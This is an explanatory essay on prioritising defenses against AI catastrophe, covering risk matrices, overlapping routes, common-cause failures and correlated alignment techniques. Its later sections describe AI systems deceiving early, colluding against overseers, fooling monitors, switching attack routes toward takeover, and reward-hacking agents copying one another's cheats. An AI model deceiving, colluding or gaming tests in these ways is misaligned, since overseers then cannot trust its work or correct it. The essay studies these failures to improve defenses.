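Many organizations grade probability and severity instead of estimating percentages, then multiply the grades or look up the pair in a colored table called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these tables can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

The two invented routes below show how this happens. Probability is grade 1 below 1%, grade 2 from 1% to 5%, and grade 3 above that. Severity is grade 1 below a million deaths, grade 2 up to 100 million, and grade 3 above that.

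| Route | Probability | Deaths | Product of grades | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% (grade 2) | 90 million (grade 2) | 4 | 3.6 million |
| Y | 6% (grade 3) | 2 million (grade 2) | 6 | 120,000 |

Y gets the higher product, although X has 30 times as many expected deaths. The grades turn the small difference in probability into a whole step and hide the huge difference in severity. Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper, repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

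The errors get worse if the more likely risks are also the milder ones, as may well be true of catastrophes. Suppose a table grades probability and severity as either low (1) or high (2), where anything over 50% is high. A route with a 60% chance of killing 15% of the population gets a 2 for probability and a 1 for severity, and its expected loss is 9% of the population. A route with a 40% chance of killing 35% gets a 1 for both, so it ranks lower even though its expected loss is 14%.

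For each of these routes, the two percentages add up to 75. If this holds for every route in the table, any route with a high grade has a smaller expected loss than any route with two low grades. The table then ranks every such pair backward, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average. Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, and Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through the proof, calls the possibility of ranking errors very counterintuitive.

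The Delphi survey's ranking by mean severity has a milder version of the problem. Its five highest risks are nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The mean also treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the step from "negligible" to "minor", which for physical harm is the step from minor injuries to more serious ones. False information made the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while misalignment missed it with about 17%. A planner who mainly cares about catastrophe should use the probability of the "catastrophic" level, though that level covers everything from a million deaths to the end of humanity.

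### When people disagree about the weights

More discussion may not settle the probabilities, since the Delphi experts still disagreed after three rounds. The planner can instead calculate the table separately with each person's figures and see which choices change.

Suppose a third project would halve the remaining risk from route C, and the budget covers two of the three projects. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, under the running example's probabilities and those of two other people.

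| | Running example | Someone worried about takeover | Someone worried about gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, C and D | 6%, 2%, 1% | 12%, 3%, 0.5% | 3%, 3%, 4% |
| Cut what is left of A by a fifth | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| Halve what is left of C | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Halve what is left of D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

The project on C ranks second under every set of probabilities, so the planner can fund it without deciding whose probabilities are right. A planner who had used only one set might not have noticed how safe a choice it was. The only remaining question is whether the rest of the money should go to A or D.

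Averaging the three sets of probabilities would hide all this. The projects would look almost equal, with gains of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 points, and D would be slightly ahead because one person gave it a high probability. Someone who trusted all three people equally might reasonably be indifferent between the projects, but few people in a real dispute trust everyone equally.

Reporting the break-even weight, the point where the better choice changes, helps people choose between A and D. With the cuts in this table, halving what is left of D is better if D is more than about a quarter as likely as A. People can apply this test without agreeing on either probability. A is the better choice for someone who thinks takeover is twenty times as likely as a gradual loss of influence, and D is better for someone who thinks they are equally likely. Only people whose ratio is close to a quarter need to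 estimate it more carefully.

Planners can also find break-even values for the cuts. If D's starting probability is 1%, the project on D would have to remove about three-quarters of the remaining risk, instead of half, to match the project on A. A funder who doubts that any project could do that has a good reason to choose the project on A.

Published estimates can help in the same way if they use the planner's definition of catastrophe. If a grant to counter power centralization is worth making whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, the Delphi survey supports the grant, because its entire business-as-usual interval is above that threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the interval spans it, and the survey isn't enough to decide whether the grant is worth making.

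Some weights also change with the wording of the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralization second, and both are near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth in concern but twentieth in severity. A planner whose budget depends on giving overreliance a high weight should find out whether the budget is meant to be based on concern or severity.

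## When several routes share a cause

Even with weighted rows, the matrix still counts each route separately, so it can overstate how much reducing the risk from one route lowers the total. For example, if a misaligned system is going to take over anyway, stopping an engineered pandemic does not prevent a catastrophe.

### Four rows, three totals

Before any intervention, the routes in the running example have probabilities of 6%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how often the routes occur in the same worlds.

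| How the routes are related | At least one catastrophe | After closing route B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude one another | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| They are independent | 11.5% | 8.8% | 2.7 points |
| B, C and D occur only where A occurs too | 6% | 6% | 0 points |

If the routes exclude one another, the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 88.5%. In the last case, every world with a catastrophe also has a takeover, so closing B would not prevent catastrophe in any of them.

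Closing a route lowers the probability of catastrophe by the probability that it would have been the only route to lead to one. If the routes are independent, closing B lowers the risk by 0.03 × 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.7 percentage points, and a project that halves B's probability lowers it by half as much. This rule assumes that closing one route doesn't change the others.

That assumption can fail when one route causes another. In the last row, closing route A removes all 6 points if takeovers cause the pandemics, seizures of power and losses of influence. If those would have happened without a takeover, at least route B's 3% remains. The overlaps are the same in both cases, so a planner has to know which routes cause the others.

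A planner who knows nothing about the overlaps can still bound the total, which is at least the largest row and at most the sum of the rows. With all four interventions in place, the remaining risk in the running example is therefore between 3.0% and 6.3%.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* recommends a similar check, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes. The planner assumes first that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, then that they are fully anti-correlated, and sees what changes. Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation. A reasonable open question in the notes is whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably.

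In the Delphi survey, 18 risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any one risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that some catastrophe is very likely, because they didn't assess the joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated".

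### A race that raises every row

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race between AI developers, and a race makes every route more likely. The figures below are invented, but they average to the probabilities in the running example.

| Route | With a race | Without a race | Average | Average if a race is half as likely | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Takeover by misaligned AI | 10% | 2% | 6% | 4% | 33% |
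| B. Engineered pandemic | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 17% |
| C. Seizure of power by a small group | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 25% |
| D. Gradual loss of human influence | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.75% | 25% |
| At least one | 17.4% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 8.4% | 26% |

The bottom line is calculated as if the routes were independent, given whether there is a race. On that basis, halving the chance of a race gains about 3.0 points, while removing route B altogether gains about 2.7. Yet halving the chance of a race looks modest in the individual rows, where it never gives a cut above a third. In row B it gives a 17% cut, compared with 100% from a perfect defense against pandemics.

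So a planner should read along the rows to see how well each route is protected, and also add up each column to estimate what an intervention does for the total. In the column above, the intervention takes 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 points off the four routes, which adds up to 3.25, close to the correct 3.0.

(Neither option in this comparison is realistic. Slowing the race and biodefense both have lower scores in the running example.)

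The race hardly changes the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is 11.4% instead of the 11.5% for independent routes. Even during a race, no route is more than 10% likely, so two rarely occur together. A rarer and more severe cause would matter much more. If a condition with a 10% chance of arising gave the four routes probabilities of 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and none could happen without it, each route's average probability would still match the running example, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall to 8.0%. Closing route B would lower that chance by only 0.9 percentage points, because in most cases where B would have happened, another route would still lead to catastrophe. Halving the chance of the condition would lower it by 4.0 points.

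A planner can find interventions on shared causes by looking for features that several routes have in common. Chin lists measures for whole classes of risk separately from those for a single pathway. For example, checking customers' identities and securing models against theft could help against most risks that involve someone intending harm.

### Which causes do routes share?

Racing is the most obvious candidate for a shared cause. Experts in the Delphi survey named race pressures and first-mover advantages as conditions that enable the most severe risks. Developers also have an economic incentive not to slow down to secure their models, because each would bear the cost itself while everyone shared the benefit. This could affect several rows, since a company in a hurry might skip tests for misalignment, release a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons, and hand more of its own decisions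 to AI. But expert comments and economic reasoning don't show how much a race raises the risk from each route, and nobody can compare this decade with the same decade without a race.

Weak or distracted institutions may be another shared cause. Ord counts strong institutions and peace between great powers as security factors, which are conditions that lower existential risk in general. He estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war would contribute more than one percentage point, which is more than most of the specific risks he examines. The estimate is one person's guess and covers existential risk from all sources. The reading notes list it among claims that the chapter hardly supports, and Ord says it is impossible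 to be precise.

It is still useful for a planner to ask, as he did, how much of the total would disappear if any given shared cause were certainly absent. Without the invented race, 6 of the 11.4 points would disappear.

One shared cause can also worsen another. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition gives AI companies a reason to press governments for weaker regulation, so a race may be one reason institutions are weak. In that case, slowing the race would achieve more than a table with separate columns for the two problems suggests.

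The last possible shared cause is a single AI system that can do many dangerous things. Saeri and colleagues observe that one model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, and that a safeguard on the model could reduce all three. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts and argue that dangerous capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Most current risk models treat such capabilities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. This cause is easier to investigate than the others because researchers can test whether the capabilities improve together across many models. Such tests wouldn't show how often people would use the capabilities to cause harm.

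Rows can also be linked because one catastrophe can lead to another. Ord notes that a disaster humanity survives may leave it more vulnerable to the next one. A pandemic that killed 50 million people might discredit a government badly enough for a small group with powerful AI to replace it. Closing route B would then also reduce the risk from route C, so biodefense would deserve a score in both rows.

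### When blocking one route opens another

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of one pathway, but that conclusions about overall risk also require checking for shared vulnerabilities and alternative routes. The alternatives matter most when a person or an AI system is choosing between them. For example, a hostile AI system that can't make a pathogen might attack the power grid instead.

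Displacement happens when blocking one route raises the probability of another. It differs from correlation, which means that two routes tend to occur, or not occur, in the same worlds. Displacement can be severe even among mutually exclusive routes, where closing a route seems most valuable.

Suppose a planner splits the 6% risk of takeover by misaligned AI into three equal rows according to the means the system would use: a pathogen, a cyberattack or bought influence. The rows are mutually exclusive because each system needs only one means. Blocking the pathogen route reduces the total risk by the full 2 percentage points only if none of the systems that would have used a pathogen would succeed another way. If three-quarters of them would, the reduction is only 0.5 points.

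A fixed table doesn't show this because the planner sets each score as if the probabilities in the other rows won't change. The planner could give vaccines a negative score in the cyberattack row, but the right number would depend on the other columns. If cyberdefenses were strong, fewer systems would succeed by switching to cyberattacks.

Jackson and colleagues describe most risk models as snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defense, whereas real attackers change tactics within a single operation and from month to month. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives phishing as an example. Attackers use what they learn from their first 100 failures to design attempt 101, so a model that treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

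A planner can record displacement in a second table that pairs each route with the others. For each blocked route, the table shows what share of the takeovers would succeed by each other route instead, and what share the block would prevent. These numbers are invented too.

| Blocked means | Succeeds with a pathogen | Succeeds with a cyberattack | Succeeds with bought influence | Prevented | Gain |
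|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | – | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 points |
| Cyberattack | 40% | – | 40% | 20% | 0.4 points |
| Bought influence | 30% | 30% | – | 40% | 0.8 points |

The three gains add up to 1.7 points, but blocking all three methods at once would gain the full 6. Defenses against an opponent that can adapt may each look like a poor investment alone but still be worth a lot together. The table doesn't show the gain from blocking only two of the three, so that needs its own estimate.

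Scoring every pair is a lot of work. As Jackson and colleagues point out, five quantities have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Displacement doubles these numbers because it has a direction. A terrorist group might turn from viruses to cyberattacks more readily than from cyberattacks to viruses. A table with 20 routes would need 380 judgments.

Most of these can be skipped, though, because displacement needs an agent that could plausibly choose either route. Hardly anyone is planning a gradual loss of human influence, so there is hardly anyone to divert. Terrorists who fail to make a virus probably can't seize a government instead. In the running example, most of the displacement would happen inside route A, where the same system chooses among several weapons. The 10% for biodefense in that row should therefore already account for systems that would switch weapons. This is a good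 reason to divide rows by who causes the harm. If they were divided by means, the switching would happen between rows, and the scores couldn't reflect it.

Displacement is also rarely complete. An agent's first choice is presumably the one it thinks most likely to work, so its alternatives should tend to be slower, more resource-intensive or easier to detect.

### Drawing the causes as a tree

A fault tree can show shared causes that a table leaves out. The analyst puts a disaster at the top, lists the events that could produce it, and then lists the events that could produce each of those. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety was the first to use the method on a large scale to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

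In a fault tree for the running example, the four routes would meet at an OR gate. A race would appear once, with lines connecting it to all four routes, so readers wouldn't mistake it for four separate problems. The analyst can then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the disaster. An event that appears in many of these sets is a promising place to intervene.

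Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a single route, in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world, and causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement to superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
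- Attempts to contain the system fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins these conditions, so reliably preventing any one of them would block the whole route. OR gates further down make this harder. For example, someone could build a seed AI by designing a new kind of system or by copying a human brain, so blocking one method leaves the other available.

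Barrett and Baum attach interventions to particular events in the tree. Review boards for risky research appear in two places, because they could stop a dangerous project from building a seed AI and could also require a project to have containment. Encouraging safety research has 30 links, because the model includes three broad approaches to safe goals, and each can fail in five ways, either before or during self-improvement. Research could help more with some of these failures than with others, but a coverage matrix would put all 30 links in one cell.

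Some interventions can also help in one way and do harm in another. Enhancing human abilities might let people keep up with a slowly improving AI and contain it, but the enhanced people might also build an unsafe one. Building a seed AI earlier could make its improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals. A review board that delayed a project would therefore allow more time for work on safe goals, but might make the AI harder to contain. Anyone who gave the board a single score would have to combine these effects, and might not notice that there were two.

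The model has serious limits as a planning tool. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. In two places in the tree, they write "AND/OR?" because they don't know which kind of gate belongs there. One of these concerns whether safe goals require work both before and during self-improvement, or either would be enough. Suppose each kind of work has an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance of unsafe goals is then 25% if either is enough and 75% if both are necessary, so uncertainty about the structure could matter more than any dispute over a percentage.

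The tree also covers only part of route A. It omits pandemics caused by people and coups by small groups. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control of the future isn't a catastrophe in itself, which excludes much of route D. The tree also has no node for a race, though they mention one as a reason to launch a seed AI early. To use the model, a planner would have to add the other routes and link the race to all of them.

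A fault tree shows the alternative routes but not which one an agent will choose after the planner blocks another, so it doesn't solve displacement. Jackson and colleagues say that analysts could build the responses of attackers and defenders into the model, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents. They warn that the first option greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate.

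### When a flat table is enough

For many decisions, a planner doesn't need to draw the tree. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, and found that they spread the money too evenly and neglected the risks people were least likely to survive. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, even though it adds fewer percentage points, because the chance of surviving both risks is then 3.6% (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8).

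A commenter replied that this hardly matters when each risk is 10% or less, because the reductions in each risk then nearly add up to the reduction in total risk. Elga agreed that the difference would be modest. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small reduction in the larger risk raises overall survival only about 10% more than an equal reduction in the smaller one. Every route in the running example carries a risk of 10% or less, even during a race.

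A flat table works well when every route would remain fairly unlikely even in the worst plausible conditions, agents can't easily switch between rows, and someone adds up the columns. Low averages aren't enough. In the case where one rare condition lies behind every route, the averages are as low as in the running example, but closing route B brings less than a third of the gain shown in its row.

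A planner who isn't sure how the routes overlap can quickly test a choice against the three cases from the start. In the earlier choice between cutting what is left of route A by a fifth and halving what is left of D, if the routes exclude one another, the project on A lowers the total by its full 0.60 points and the project on D by its full 0.40. If the routes are independent, the gains are 0.59 and 0.38 points. If D occurs only where A occurs too, the project on D gains nothing. The project on A does no worse in any of the three cases, so the planner can choose it without estimating any correlations.

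Jackson and colleagues take a similar view of risk models in general. Two models may disagree widely about expected damage but rank interventions in the same order, and the order may matter more for setting priorities. They also caution that modeling the links between quantities can introduce new numbers so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

If the ranking changes from case to case, the planner should stop judging projects one at a time. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete ways of dividing the budget, each labeled with its effect on the total risk. Similarly, the economics paper *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

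## When several defenses fail together

Shared causes can disable defenses as well as trigger routes to catastrophe. The running example's 3.02% remaining risk of takeover by misaligned AI comes from multiplying the effects of three interventions, but these may overlap more or less than multiplying assumes. If biodefense and slowing the race stop only takeovers that alignment research would have stopped anyway, the remaining risk is 4.2%, the same as with alignment research alone, even though the row has three ticks.

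If no two interventions ever stop the same takeover, 2.4% is left. The 3.02% is one guess within that range.

Planners who use several interventions against the same route to catastrophe are relying on defense in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. The layers help less if they fail in the same circumstances.

### The arithmetic of a shared failure

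Suppose two layers each fail 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose half of each layer's failures come from a common cause, such as a power cut. This cause disables both layers 10% of the time. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own 10% of the time, and both do so 1% of the time. In total, both layers fail 11% of the time, almost three times the rate for independent layers.

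More layers of the same kind hardly help.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, and K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. For n similar layers:

chance that all fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here q is the chance that any one layer fails, and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause. The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so the total can't fall below βq, which is 10% in the example. Rausand and Lundteigen show the same thing for industrial safety systems in their teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, where the common-cause term is the same whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three.

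A planner can get below the floor only by making the layers fail less often or share fewer of their failures. If β falls from 50% to 25%, the chance that both layers fail drops to 7.3%. Adding more layers with β still at 50% could not bring the risk that low.

Correlation between failures matters most when the layers look strong, so a row of high scores deserves more suspicion than a row of modest ones. Two layers that each fail 80% of the time will both fail 64% of the time if their failures are independent and 80% if they always fail together, a fairly small difference. For two layers that each fail 20% of the time, the figures are 4% and 20%.

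The model is crude because it treats every common cause as disabling all the layers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) points out in its handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) that the model ignores cases in which only some of them fail. Nuclear plant owners have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, but the NRC still considers it useful when a simpler approach will do or when information about common causes is limited, as information about how AI defenses fail certainly is.

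The 50% is invented, and it's high for hardware. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in one international safety standard gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist gives 30% for equipment that gets the worst grade on everything. But with three layers that each fail 20% of the time, even a β of 10% raises the chance of total failure from 0.8% to 2.6%.

Using different kinds of equipment helps, though they can still fail from the same cause. Nuclear plants have backup cooling pumps with different kinds of drive so that one problem won't stop them all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps. The NRC recorded no similar failure across different pump types between 2006 and 2020, so the variety was probably still worthwhile. Separation seems to help too. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause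 failures, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units.

### Seven alignment techniques and how they might fail

Nobody has failure records like these for AI alignment methods, but planners can at least ask when each method is likely to fail. Dung and Mai (2025) did this for seven techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work dedicated to the question of which techniques share failures.

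They define a failure mode, here called a failure condition, as a condition in which there is a non-negligible chance that a technique won't provide safety. They chose seven that might affect many techniques at once:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or lost performance that safety requires, often called a safety tax.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
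- Early deception: systems start pretending to share human goals early in their development.
- Collusion: systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalization: systems that behaved well in alignment training behave dangerously in new situations.

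Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system, in the hope that the system will outperform its supervisor.

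The other four are debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

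Their table gives the following results.

| Technique | May fail under | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalization | – |
| RLAIF | Everything except cost | – |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Everything except cost | – |
| Debate | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalization | Cost |
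| Representation engineering | Early deception, bad generalization | – |
| Scientist AI | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | Cost, bad generalization | – |

The cheap techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, share almost all their failure conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization may fail wherever RLHF may fail, and also under collusion. A company that used all three would have three layers of defense, but they would not handle any condition on the list that RLHF alone would not. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared training process and their reliance on evaluation being easier than generation.

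A planner could easily tick all three against route A. Entering those scores into the remaining-risk formula as independent reductions in risk would make the row look far safer than it is. Dung and Mai illustrate how large the error can be with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

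Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because each seems to work where the other fails. Developers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that deceives early might trick it. A successful debate could expose that deception. Collusion could ruin a debate, but representation engineering doesn't depend on several systems checking one another. In their table, bad generalization is the only condition that defeats both. Dung and Mai also think the pair might be affordable, unlike Scientist AI or iterated amplification.

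They consider it an open question whether debate works in practice. When they wrote, they knew of no state-of-the-art model trained with it, and they call their whole analysis exploratory. Counting failure conditions also doesn't measure how likely they are, so a technique with two likely conditions may be worse than one with five unlikely ones. The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety tests and governance, some of which may fail quite differently from anything on the list.

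### Where the table and the text disagree

The corrections below come from comparing Dung and Mai's table with their text. They are not Dung and Mai's own.

The largest discrepancy concerns iterated amplification, which the table marks as not vulnerable to early deception or collusion. According to the text, systems trained this way could still become superhuman, and so "may be prone to deception" or to collusion between AIs working on different subtasks. The text later lists debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception might not defeat, which again implies that iterated amplification is vulnerable.

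If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure conditions instead of two: cost, early deception, collusion and bad generalization. (A more cautious correction would mark the two new ones as unclear. But a failure condition only requires a non-negligible chance of failure, and "may be prone" seems to meet that standard.)

This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure conditions, and suggest that publicly funded projects could pay for them. But in the original table, iterated amplification ties with representation engineering at two each. With four, it has twice as many as representation engineering, and it shares early deception and bad generalization with all three cheap techniques. Spending public money on it would then need a different justification.

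There are also two smaller discrepancies. The text concludes that high or fast-growing capability is a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. The discussion also implies that representation engineering is safe from bad generalization, while the table and the detailed analysis both treat that as a serious problem. After correction, Scientist AI no longer has the fewest failure conditions, because it has two definite and one unclear, while representation engineering has two definite and none unclear. But Scientist AI still avoids early deception and bad generalization, which may defeat all three cheap techniques, so the corrections weaken the case for it less than the case for iterated amplification.

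The version Dung and Mai (2026) published in conference proceedings has the same table and text, so the mismatches got through review. Such mismatches are easy to make because people often fill in a table and write the reasons at different times. Readers usually copy only the table.

### When two conditions hold at once

A table like this shows the effect of one condition at a time. Debate holds up under early deception and representation engineering holds up under collusion, so the pair appears to cover both. But if systems deceive early and also collude, both defenses may fail, representation engineering because of the deception and debate because of the collusion.

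This pair is weakest against early deception, which may defeat representation engineering and leave only debate. Debate may then fail because of capability, collusion, emergent misalignment or hard evaluation. Cost could also rule it out, since a company that finds debate too expensive won't use it.

This matters more if the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose early deception and collusion each have a 30% chance of holding. If they're independent, both hold 9% of the time. If collusion occurs in two-thirds of the cases with early deception, both hold 20% of the time. The higher figure seems more realistic, because systems that already hide their goals from people would probably find it useful to cooperate with one another. That's a guess about future systems, and nobody has measured it.

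A planner doesn't need to check every combination of conditions. Seven conditions make 21 pairs, and most either leave at least one layer working or include a condition that disables every layer by itself. The pairs worth discussing are those that disable every layer in a row of the matrix and could plausibly have the same cause.

### Defenses built from similar models

Many proposed defenses use one AI system to check another. The evidence so far suggests that buying the checks from different companies does less to make them independent than one might expect.

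*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Kohli's test of nine leading AI judges from seven model families. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The forecasting result probably overstates the problem for safety checks, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they share no data.

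*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared reading a model's internal activity with reading its written answers as ways to judge whether claims are true, using pairs drawn from 15 openly available models. Pairs of internal probes wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers. The improvement came from better accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 against 0.25). For a planner, this means q fell while β probably didn't.

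Similar AI agents can also lead one another to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, and told them not to cheat to pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

Those two figures show how badly multiplication can go wrong. If one agent cheated 7% of the time and a second did so independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat and follows it 94% of the time, both cheat in about 6.6%. (This is only a rough comparison, because the figures come from different experiments.)

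Vaid also added a reviewer, an AI agent running the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw them then cheated. A planner who scored the reviewer only on the share of cheats it caught would have given it about 99% and missed that the cheats were still spreading.

Engineers call this a cascading failure, since one failure leads to the next, and usually treat it separately from a common cause. The distinction matters because varying the layers reduces common causes, while a cascade can also be stopped by cutting the link between layers. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

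Using a different model might also stop accepted cheats from being copied. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The OpenAI models and two small open models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a planner can't assume that one company's models will resist copying cheats in every setting.

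The experiments were limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. In large networks of agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The results give planners good reason not to count ten copies of one model as ten separate layers of defense, though they don't measure how often AI monitors would fail together during an attempted takeover.

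### An opponent who looks for the holes

The calculations so far assume that defenses fail by accident. But a terrorist or a hostile AI system, unlike a power cut, might study a plant's defenses and choose the worst moment to strike. Such an opponent can make two layers fail together, even if they have nothing in common, by finding a separate way through each. In that case, estimates of how often the layers fail together by chance may be a poor guide to how safe they are.

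In the blog post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2025) argues that many weak layers can be worse than one strong layer when defenses fail together. Adding more ordinary firewalls and antivirus software will not keep out a government's hackers if they know about unfixed flaws. Extra layers also make a system more complicated, which creates more places for mistakes and gives an attacker more to exploit.

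The invented figures below show when this is true. One attacker in ten is an expert who can get through any weak layer. Each weak layer independently stops half of the other attackers. A strong layer stops 80% of experts and 95% of everyone else.

| Defenses | Experts who get through | Others who get through | All attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weak layers | 100% | 3.1% | 12.8% |
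| Ten weak layers | 100% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| One strong layer | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| One strong and five weak | 20% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Ten weak layers of defense can do worse than one strong layer if the same attackers can get past all ten. If 10% of attackers are experts who can do this, at least 10% will get through however many weak layers are added. A planner worried about AI takeover (route A) should probably assume that most of the attackers are experts, because a system capable of taking over would be very good at finding holes in the defenses.

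The last line of the table supports a comment on the post that safety engineers add barriers because even a very good one can fail, not because defense in depth makes weak barriers acceptable. OscarD replied that limited resources still force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both are right, since the weak layers are worth having alongside the strong one, but money spent on a sixth weak layer might have paid for the strong layer.

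To show that a superintelligent system is aligned, OscarD would much prefer one strong, simple argument that people can check to several fuzzy ones. OscarD admits that arguments that strong are hard to find, and that any argument may contain an unnoticed mistake. That is a reason to keep other layers of defense. OscarD also worries that researchers who find alignment too hard will build small defenses instead and never really attempt the main problem.

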